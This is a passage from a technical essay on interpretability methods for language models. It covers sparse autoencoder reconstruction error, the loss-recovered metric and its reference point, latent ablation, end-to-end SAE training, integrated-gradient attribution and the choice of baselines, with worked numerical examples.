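The two results are compatible because "pathological" means worse than expected, and the two tests define the expected harm differently. Gurnee found that SAE errors do more harm than errors with no structure, and Lee and Heimersheim confirmed it. Lee and Heimersheim also compared SAE errors with changes that resemble the natural differences between texts, and found that the SAE errors mostly do no more harm than those changes. But the changes can themselves do harm. If activations are sums of concept directions, then the difference between two real activations is also a sum of concept directions, as Lee and Heimersheim point out, and moving x along it changes which concepts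 x represents. SAE errors that do equal harm are therefore far from harmless. The second result makes it more likely that the errors consist of ordinary information that the SAE missed, and less likely that the reconstructions trigger some strange response.

Both studies used GPT-2 small. Work on larger models has examined SAE errors in other ways. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found the errors surprisingly predictable. A linear function of x predicts between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and in most layers it predicts 80–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. The paper summarises Lee and Heimersheim's result by saying that the effect "disappears",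 which is stronger than Lee and Heimersheim's own account of the differences between layers.

So SAEs systematically miss certain parts of the activation, which fits the idea of missed information. Engels and colleagues then split each error into the part that a linear function of x predicts and the rest, and measured how much each part raised the model's loss. Both parts raised it roughly in proportion to their size. This does not settle Gurnee's question, because they did not compare the errors with random ones of the same length.

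Reconstruction did less damage in a more recent test on Gemma, at least for one task. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) replaced a single residual state with its reconstruction on 500 test examples. The task's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by at most 0.014. Agreement with the original outputs, averaged over ten layers, was between 0.873 and 0.975, so the outputs changed more often than the F1 score alone would suggest. The paper also used the SAE to study how prompt tuning and similar methods shift the model's internal states. Although reconstruction had little effect on the F1 score, its error in early layers was sometimes larger than the shift itself, so the paper restricted that analysis to late layers.

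### Loss recovered and its reference point

Researchers usually report the damage from splicing as a percentage. They run the model on ordinary text three times, once as it is, once with reconstructions spliced in and once with zeros in place of the activations, and compare the cross-entropy losses:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

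The score depends on the zero-ablated model as much as on the SAE. Suppose the original loss is 2 and splicing raises it to 3:

| Replacement that defines 0% | Loss with that replacement | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 13 | 1 − 1/11 = 91% |
| Mean activation | 5 | 1 − 1/3 = 67% |

The reconstruction and the damage are the same in both rows.

Zeros are a very weak standard for the residual stream. If the stream is zero at every position, later layers receive the same vector everywhere, and the model outputs the same probabilities whatever the text. Those probabilities may also be worse than uniform. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A loss of 13 would mean that the zeros were removing information and also pushing the model towards wrong answers. Li and Janson call this second kind of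 damage spoofing.

The proof about optimal ablation also applies to this loss, so if researchers used the best constant to define 0%, the SAE's score would be no higher than with zeros or the mean. But they would have to fit a new constant for every site and dataset.

The zero reference also makes scores from different parts of a model hard to compare. Suppose zeroing one MLP layer raises the loss by only 0.1, because the rest of the network works nearly as well without it, and splicing an SAE into that layer raises the loss by 0.05. This SAE scores 50%, while the residual-stream SAE in the table scores 91% even though it raises the loss twenty times as much.

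Within one site and dataset, though, the choice of reference doesn't change the ranking. L_original and L_zero are fixed, so the score is a straight-line function of the spliced loss, and any other fixed reference with a higher loss than the original puts the SAEs in the same order. Zeros are therefore enough for finding out which of two SAEs reconstructs better. The reference matters when the percentage is used to measure how much of the model's behaviour the SAE captures. For example, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) takes high loss recovery as confirmation that its SAEs preserve "the model's predictive behavior across all layers", which the percentage alone can't establish.

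Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score well. With their own SAE's reconstructions spliced in, GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeros, but its loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

They prefer the second number, the share of the original training compute needed to train a model with the same loss. The two figures can differ so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Cutting compute to a tenth then multiplies the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which raises a loss of 2 to 2.24. If the zero-ablated loss is 13, a loss of 2.24 still gives a score of about 98%.

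The scale of the compute-based measure does not depend on any replacement value, but the measure requires a curve relating loss to compute for similar models, and most people who train SAEs on someone else's model don't have one. A spliced model may also have different abilities from a smaller model with the same loss, since the SAE may have removed some abilities entirely and left others untouched.

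Zeros remain a common reference. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of eight evaluations, define loss recovered with the zero-ablated model. The benchmark's KL score, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives it, uses zeros as well:

KL score = 1 − KL(original‖spliced) / KL(original‖zeroed)

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, does name the reference, calling the measure "zero-ablation-normalised". One of his compressed SAEs recovers 84% as much of the loss as a full-sized one while storing 293 times fewer decoder values. This 84% is relative to the full-sized SAE's own score, so it doesn't show how much of the loss remains unrecovered. If the full-sized SAE had scored 95%, the compressed one would score about 80%, leaving about four times as much of the loss unrecovered. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead measures against the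 mean activation, so a score of 0 means the reconstruction does no better than the mean vector.

Loss recovered has another weakness that no choice of reference can fix. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4, token A 0.5 and token B 0.05, and the spliced model gives A 0.05 and B 0.5, with all other probabilities unchanged. The loss is the same and the score is 100%, but the KL divergence is about 1.04 and the most likely token has changed from A to B, both of which are wrong.

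An SAE can even do better on loss recovered while doing worse on KL divergence. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions lower the loss below that of the original model, which would push loss recovered above 100%. Its KL divergence is more than four times that of a TopK SAE at the same sparsity. The paper argues that the reconstruction discards information irrelevant to the next token, and that the KL divergence is higher because this sharpens the predictions, not because the reconstruction is poor. Even if this is right, the SAE has changed the model's behaviour, so the higher KL divergence is still a fault for someone who wants to explain the original model.

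High fidelity is also weak evidence that the latents are useful. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, and reveal no structure. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other SAEs on loss recovered but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

### Ablating a single latent

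A researcher can also use an SAE to ablate something much smaller than a component. To find out what one latent does, they change its value and decode the result. Zero is a more natural replacement here than for a whole activation, because a latent is usually zero, whereas a residual stream of zeros never occurs on real text. If an SAE has 65,536 latents and 64 are active at each token, the average latent is active on only about one token in a thousand, so later layers nearly always work without it.

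Replacing a sparse latent with its mean has little advantage over replacing it with zero. Suppose a latent is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1, which it never takes as a value. Replacing it with zero gives a mean squared error of 0.01 × 10² = 1, and replacing it with the mean gives 0.99. Zeroing also leaves the latent unchanged on 99% of tokens, while using the mean changes it on every token. Setting thousands of latents to their means makes many that are normally off slightly active at the same time, a combination that no natural input produces.

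Even zeroing all the latents differs from zeroing the activation. The decoder then outputs b_dec, the learned centre, instead of a vector of zeros.

Setting a latent to zero can still produce an unusual activation, however. Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, so zero is an unusual value for them. A latent that is usually off may also be on whenever certain others are, so zeroing it alone creates a new combination. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested how much combinations matter by building artificial activations from SAE latents and inserting them at an early layer of GPT-2 small. Real activations lie on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the final layer. The plateaus around the artificial activations were less pronounced, even when the latents had the same pattern of similarities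 to one another as in a real activation. Reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference. The researchers replaced every active latent, though, so removing just one should usually be a much milder change.

A concept can also be present when its latent is inactive. In what Karvonen, Rager and colleagues call feature absorption, a latent for words that start with S might be active on 95% of such words and inactive on the rest, because other latents represent the concept there. Zeroing the obvious latent would then leave part of the concept in place. Two of SAEBench's tests zero a small group of latents and check whether a simple classifier can still detect the concept. The concept disappears completely only if the group contains every latent that represents it.

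These two tests are the weakest part of the benchmark. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends that researchers stop using both. He evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For one of the tests, which measures whether zeroing one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected, the standard deviation was 16–39% of the average score when only a few latents were zeroed. He also found that both tests gave an SAE worse scores as its training progressed when 500 latents were zeroed. Neither result shows that zero is the wrong replacement for a latent, because the unreliability may come from other parts of the tests.

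### What happens to the reconstruction error

Anyone who ablates a latent must also decide what to do with e, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. The simplest procedure is to change the latents from z to z′, decode them, and write the result into the model. But this also deletes e. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend adding the error back:

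x′ = b_dec + W_dec z′ + e = x + W_dec (z′ − z)

The second form follows because x = b_dec + W_dec z + e. It shows that only the edited latents now change the activation. If z′ = z, nothing changes, which gives an easy check on the code.

The earlier example, in which later layers compute the first coordinate plus ten times the third, shows the difference. The latent with value 3 is the one to ablate:

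| Version | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4, 0.5) | 8 |
| Reconstruction spliced in | (3, 4, 0) | 3 |
| Latent zeroed, error kept | (0, 4, 0.5) | 5 |
| Latent zeroed, error dropped | (0, 4, 0) | 0 |

The latent contributes 3, which the third row correctly shows as a fall from 8 to 5. If the researcher drops the error and compares with the original model, the result falls by 8, but most of that apparent effect comes from the missing error.

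One could instead compare the last row with the second, since both omit the error. This also gives 3, but only because the example is linear. Suppose later layers subtract 4 from the result and then set negative values to zero. The spliced model now outputs 0 both before and after the ablation, so the latent appears to do nothing. With the error kept, the ablation lowers the output from 4 to 1. Dropping the error means measuring the latent's effect in a damaged model, where it may have a different effect or none.

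Keeping the error also has drawbacks. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the edited activation can still be off-distribution, because e comes from the original activation and stays the same while the latents change. The error may also contain part of the concept that the researcher wants to remove. This is plausible because Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of x predicts much of the error, so the error contains systematic information about x. Ablating a latent while keeping the error can therefore underestimate how much the model depends on the concept, even if it correctly measures the effect of that latent.

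Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, kept the reconstruction error in all their interventions. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked the latents by how strongly their activity was associated with the answer across prompts. Zeroing the top-ranked latent had almost no effect on the probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent changed the activation only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403. They selected this example after the main analysis to illustrate the contrast, so it is not typical.

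Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether zeroing a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Predictions based on how the latent and the answer varied together across prompts were correct in only 17–35% of those cases. A researcher who chooses a good replacement value can therefore still pick the wrong latent to ablate.

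### Training SAEs on the model's output

An ordinary SAE learns to minimise ‖x − x̂‖², which penalises errors equally whether later layers rely on the affected direction or ignore it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed training the SAE to reduce the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model and the spliced model on the same text. The language model's weights stay fixed. The latents should then represent whatever the model needs for its predictions, not just whatever varies most in the data.

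Braun and colleagues reported that end-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active latents as standard SAEs to preserve the same performance, and found no loss of interpretability.

As with optimal ablation, the replacement can produce the right output in an unnatural way. In the three-coordinate example, an end-to-end SAE could output any x̂ whose first coordinate plus ten times its third equals 8, such as (8, 0, 0), which is far from the original (3, 4, 0.5). Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also has to match the original activations in later layers, which makes it harder for the spliced model to reach the same output through different computations.

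Lee and Heimersheim found signs of this in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Reconstructions from end-to-end SAEs were typically far from the original activation but had little effect on the output. When they extended the error in the same direction, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. The errors of ordinary SAEs behaved much more like changes with the covariance of real activations.

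Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the directions of individual latents. The end-to-end latents did not have a stronger effect, even though training selected them for their influence on the output. At similar sparsity, the latents of the basic end-to-end SAE had the weakest effect of the three kinds. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these directions are spread more evenly through the space, like isotropic noise. They add that comparing at equal sparsity may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs, because these preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of latents.

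The main practical obstacle to end-to-end training is the compute it requires. Braun and colleagues reported that it was 2.5 times slower. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that it takes about four times the compute of ordinary training, and often more. An ordinary SAE learns from stored activations, so researchers can stop the language model at the layer they need and use the same activations for several SAEs. An end-to-end SAE needs the model's final output, which depends on that SAE's own reconstructions. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen multiplies 4 for the extra passes, 2 for running the whole model and 6 for not sharing activations, so running the language model could take up to 48 times as much compute.

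He found that most of the benefit is available more cheaply. He trained SAEs in the ordinary way and switched to a combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run:

loss = ½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL )

The weight α changes from batch to batch so that both terms contribute equally. In Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this reduced the extra loss from splicing by 20–50%. On Gemma, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, but did worse with only 20.

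Several other small corrections had similar effects, and combining them added almost nothing. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs have a common, easily corrected source of error. If he is right, a noticeable part of the damage from splicing comes from how researchers train SAEs, not from a failure to find the right latents. But reducing the damage did not consistently make the latents more useful. For standard ReLU SAEs, scores improved on tests of whether latents match known concepts and separate related facts, but fell on one of the two latent-zeroing tests that Chanin considers unreliable.

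*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to suit the SAE. Small changes to the model's weights let it work better with the reconstructions, and this takes much less compute than end-to-end training. But the SAE then describes a model whose weights have changed. Li and Janson raise the same objection to retraining a network before ablating it.

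## How far the comparison with input baselines holds

Patching every component separately takes too much compute in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Some of these estimates use integrated gradients, with an internal activation in place of the pixels and the replacement value in place of the baseline. The comparison with image attribution is literal for these methods because they use the same formula.

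### Integrated gradients on internal activations

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, look for circuits made of SAE latents. To score a latent, they take two prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and estimate how the model's choice between "is" and "are" would change if the latent had its value from the second prompt. With m for the model's preference, a_clean for the latent's original value and a_patch for its value on the other prompt, the estimate is

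effect ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) × (average of ∂m/∂a at points between a_patch and a_clean)

This is integrated gradients with a_patch as the baseline. The sign is reversed because the formula measures the effect of moving to the baseline instead of away from it.

Suppose latent A is active on singular nouns and latent B is active on all nouns. Suppose also that later layers compute the preference for "is" over "are" as m = B × min(A, 1).

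1. Run the model on both prompts and store the latents. On "The teacher", A is 2 and B is 3, so m is 3. On "The teachers", A is 0 and B is still 3.
2. Take ten evenly spaced values of A, from 0 to 1.8.
3. Find the slope of m with respect to A at each value. It is 3 at the five values below 1 and 0 at the other five, for an average of 1.5.
4. Multiply the average slope by the change in A, which is 0 − 2 = −2. The score is −3.

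An actual patch would also lower m by 3. Attribution patching, which takes less compute, uses only the slope at the original value. That slope is 0 because min(A, 1) has levelled off, so the method gives A an effect of 0.

The faster method also failed in a real model when Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used it to score connections in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. The resulting circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 connections, probably because the smaller ones lacked a crucial connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which circuits found with integrated gradients included.

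Like an input feature, a latent gets a score of zero if it equals its baseline value, even when the output depends on it. Latent B is 3 on both prompts, so the first factor in its score is zero, although the preference for "is" would disappear without B. When Marks and colleagues have only one prompt, they use zero as the baseline. If we compare one latent at a time with zero, B scores −3, the same as A.

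An exact patch would also give B a score of zero, because overwriting B with the value it already has changes nothing, just as painting a black pixel black doesn't change a classifier's output. The zero is therefore not caused by using gradients. It is the right score for a study of how the model picks the verb's number, since B does not help to choose between "is" and "are". But the resulting circuit does not include everything the model needs to produce "is".

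Hanna and colleagues' own method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), has the same limitation. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by an average gradient at the receiving component. It computes this average by running the model on blends of the two prompts' token embeddings in several proportions. Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the measure. Attribution patching can't use it because the divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched run, where its gradient is zero.

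Both methods evaluate the model in states it may never reach, even when both endpoints come from real prompts. Sturmfels and colleagues note in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that a blend of two photographs generally doesn't belong to the training distribution. The same is true of a blend of two sets of embeddings, or of a latent at half its usual value.

Integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 steps on images, but EAP-IG works with five. Hanna and colleagues suggest that activations on two matched prompts lie closer together than a photograph and a black square, which may make the path shorter. They also suggest that finding a good circuit may not require accurate scores. Their results give this some support, since averaging just the gradients at the two ends did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks.

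### A baseline for every layer

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies integrated gradients between adjacent layers to measure how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. Using the method this way creates two complications that image attribution doesn't have.

An image needs one baseline, but each layer of a network needs its own, and one layer's baseline may not map to the next layer's. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the next layer applies ReLU, so its output is 0 or 1. The means are 0 and 0.5, but ReLU(0) = 0. When the activation is 1, the attributions from a mean baseline add up to ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1, although the next layer's output is only 0.5 above its own mean. A zero baseline has the same problem if the layer's function doesn't map 0 to 0. Apollo Research found no principled way to choose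 between zero and the mean.

Taking the baselines from a run on another prompt would solve this particular problem, though the post does not discuss that option. In such a run, the network computes each layer's activation from the layer before, so the baselines are consistent across layers.

The other complication is that an image has fixed axes, its pixels, while a layer's activation is a vector that we can describe with any set of axes. Apollo Research therefore requires an attribution method to behave sensibly when the axes rotate. If we rotate them until one points from the baseline to the activation, the two differ only along that axis, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. For an activation of (3, 4), a baseline of zero assigns all the credit to the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a baseline of (3, 0) assigns it all to (0, 1). When we choose the axes this way, the baseline alone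 determines which direction gets the credit for a given activation, regardless of what later layers compute. Apollo Research avoids this trivial answer by combining attributions over many inputs.

A commenter on the post rejects completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the total change, and sees no reason to care about gradients at the baseline. Ablation relies on neither, since it changes the activation and measures the result directly, but it still needs a replacement value.

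### What both fields lack

Few published works make the comparison explicitly. Hanna and colleagues call attribution patching "essentially identical" to an older method that multiplies an input's gradient by its distance from a baseline. Li and Janson connect the importance of components to the statistical study of variable importance. They add that internal components raise new difficulties because one often determines another exactly. Sarpong and Commey mostly leave mechanistic interpretability out of their survey of feature attribution. The shared formula and ancestry are documented, but most of the parallels and differences below are inferences from the two fields' definitions and results.

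Neither ablation nor feature attribution has a natural way to represent missing information, and in both, researchers don't know the right answer for a real network unless they have planted one. Mueller and colleagues used patching to measure the exact effect of each connection in a model trained to contain a particular circuit. These exact effects scored only 0.28 at separating the circuit's connections from the rest, below the 0.44 for random values. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the same effects, scored 0.73 with the same replacement. The exact version used fewer examples, which may explain some of the gap. Without a known circuit to check against, researchers might have trusted the exact measurement.

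Researchers in both fields also tend to test a method with the same baseline or replacement that the method uses, as happened with blurred baselines and counterfactual ablation. Hanna and colleagues likewise use the same altered prompts to score connections and to test the finished circuits. They expect mean ablation to give similar results, but this is doubtful given how much Miller and colleagues' scores changed with the replacement.

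Marks and colleagues scored latents with values from the other prompt, but tested the resulting circuits by overwriting everything outside them with averages. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes (latents and SAE error terms) explained most of the performance on agreement tasks, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Because the search and the test used different replacements, a match between them can't account for the result.

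### True to the model or true to the data

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) brings 26 attribution methods into one framework. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The longest argument about removal concerns Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can become known. When only some features are known, researchers can again fill in the rest without regard to the known ones (marginal removal, which many papers call interventional) or with values that fit them (conditional or observational removal).

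Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal with a small example. A model has two inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data both are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. When both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
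| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional removal, knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Learning x₂ first therefore raises the expected output by 0.5, while learning it second adds nothing. x₂ gets the average, 0.25, which is half the total credit, even though the model never uses it. x₁ gets the other 0.25. Under marginal removal, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets nothing.

Janzing and colleagues say the mistake comes from confusing observing a value with setting it. We are explaining a program, and we can set one of its inputs without changing the others, even if the facts they represent are closely linked in the world. The objection is that marginal removal then runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report this as the problem of "impossible data points" in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

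Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model uses, so the attribution should be true to the model. They trained a model on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top-ranked ones to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with marginal rankings. However, this test could hardly have come out otherwise. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is

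φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is the feature's weight and μ_i its average. This is exactly how much the output falls when we set the feature to its average, so the test repeats the definition.

A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares more about the disease than about the model. To imitate this case, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal Shapley values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had ignored. In another example, conditional values gave credit to body mass index for a mortality prediction, although the model did not use it. Such credit could help reveal that a model relies on proxies for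 a forbidden feature.

Li and Janson hint at a link with ablation by calling resampling "marginal", but the rest of the comparison is an inference. Resample ablation draws its replacement without regard to the original input, as marginal removal does. Marginal removal also takes all the missing features from the same example, so they still fit one another. The closest equivalent in ablation is therefore to resample several components from the same input. Drawing a separate input for each component breaks up more of the natural combinations than marginal removal would.

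A conditional ablation would replace a component's activation with a value sampled from those consistent with the network's other activations. If we condition on all of them, this changes nothing, because the earlier components determine the activation exactly and only its original value is consistent with them. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually don't fully determine a missing pixel, so conditional removal still removes some information. A usable version inside a network must therefore hold fixed only part of the information in the other activations. Counterfactual ablation does this for the two-name task by keeping the template and changing the names.

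Even then, a matched prompt differs from a conditional draw. Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common in a template. If the original subject is plural, a conditional draw is also plural half the time, and then it changes nothing. A matched prompt always switches to the singular, so its average effect on a signed measure such as the logit difference is twice as large.

Ablation is meant to explain the model, so by Chen and colleagues' reasoning it should be true to the model. This favours resampling over conditional replacement, and seems right for finding components that the model doesn't use, like x₂ in the example. But impossible combinations of values are a bigger problem in a deep network than in a model that just returns x₁, because they can activate pathways that natural inputs don't. The measured effect then correctly describes how the model responds to an artificial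 state, but not what it does on real text.

### Does a network make the choice easier?

Zero has a clearer meaning for a component than for a pixel. A component that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas a black pixel is still a colour. This makes zero less arbitrary for components, but the effect of zeroing a head still depends on whether a constant is in the head's output or in the layer's bias. Suppose a head's output averages 5 along some direction. We can subtract 5 from its output and add 5 to the layer's bias without changing the model's output on any input. Zeroing the head removes the 5 in the original model but leaves it in place in the rewritten one. Mean and resample ablation give the same result in both versions, because their replacement values shift along with the head's output.

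Natural replacement values are easy to sample in both settings. Researchers can collect a component's activations by running the model on more text, and they can sample photographs to use as image baselines, as expected gradients does. Ablation has more of an advantage for conditional samples, which have to fit with whatever is left unchanged. To fill a hole in a photograph plausibly, researchers need a second model that has learned how pixels depend on each other. For a templated prompt, they can write another prompt from the same template and run the network on it to get activations that fit together. This helps only where templates exist, and someone still has to decide what the template keeps fixed.

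Matched prompts come closest to solving the baseline problem, because the choice of pair defines what we are measuring. Janzing and colleagues observe that a feature's responsibility for an output is meaningless until we specify what the input should have been instead. Replacing "The keys" with "The key" specifies this precisely. The idea also applies to input attribution, where we could explain a classifier's score for one photograph by comparing it with another. However, two photographs rarely match pixel for pixel the way two prompts can match token for token.

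But a matched prompt defines the question as well as answering it. If the alteration replaces a name with a random one, Mueller and colleagues note, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. The numbers that Hanna and colleagues give for GPT-2 small show how much this can matter. They put a circuit on a scale where the model's logit difference on altered prompts counts as 0% and its logit difference on the originals as 100%. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the score of a circuit with no preference between the two answers:

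| Task | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Score of a circuit with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 3.80 | 0.03 | −1% |
| Naming a capital's country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 52% |
| Gender stereotypes about jobs | 0.88 | −3.22 | 79% |

The altered two-name prompts replace the repeated name with a third one, so the model gives neither original name a clearly higher probability. They resemble the near-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for images. The altered stereotype prompts replace a word like "nurse" with "man", which makes the other pronoun much more probable. A circuit with no gender bias would score 79% on this task. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that score at least 85%, and a score of 85% corresponds to a logit difference of about 0.27, less than a third of the model's bias. Their score measures how well a circuit distinguishes "nurse" from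 "man", and only a small part of it concerns the stereotype.

The last difference is that components affect one another and input pixels do not, which makes attribution harder. Suppose component P affects the output only through component Q. Patching either one changes the output by the full amount, say 3, so their scores add up to 6. Pixel scores can divide a total without double counting, but component scores can do so only across components that don't feed into one another, such as the features of a single layer. Ablating a component may also cause others to compensate, as the backup heads do, whereas replacing some pixels leaves the rest unchanged.

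The parallel with input attribution is closer when the features cause one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) intervenes to set feature values, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but also credits each feature with its indirect effects through other features. This requires knowing which features cause which, and that is often uncertain in data about people or diseases. In a network, the architecture shows which components can affect which. Researchers can let later components respond to an ablation and measure its total effect, or hold them at their original values and measure its direct effect. A complete description of an ablation therefore has to state what was held fixed as well as what replaced the ablated activation.
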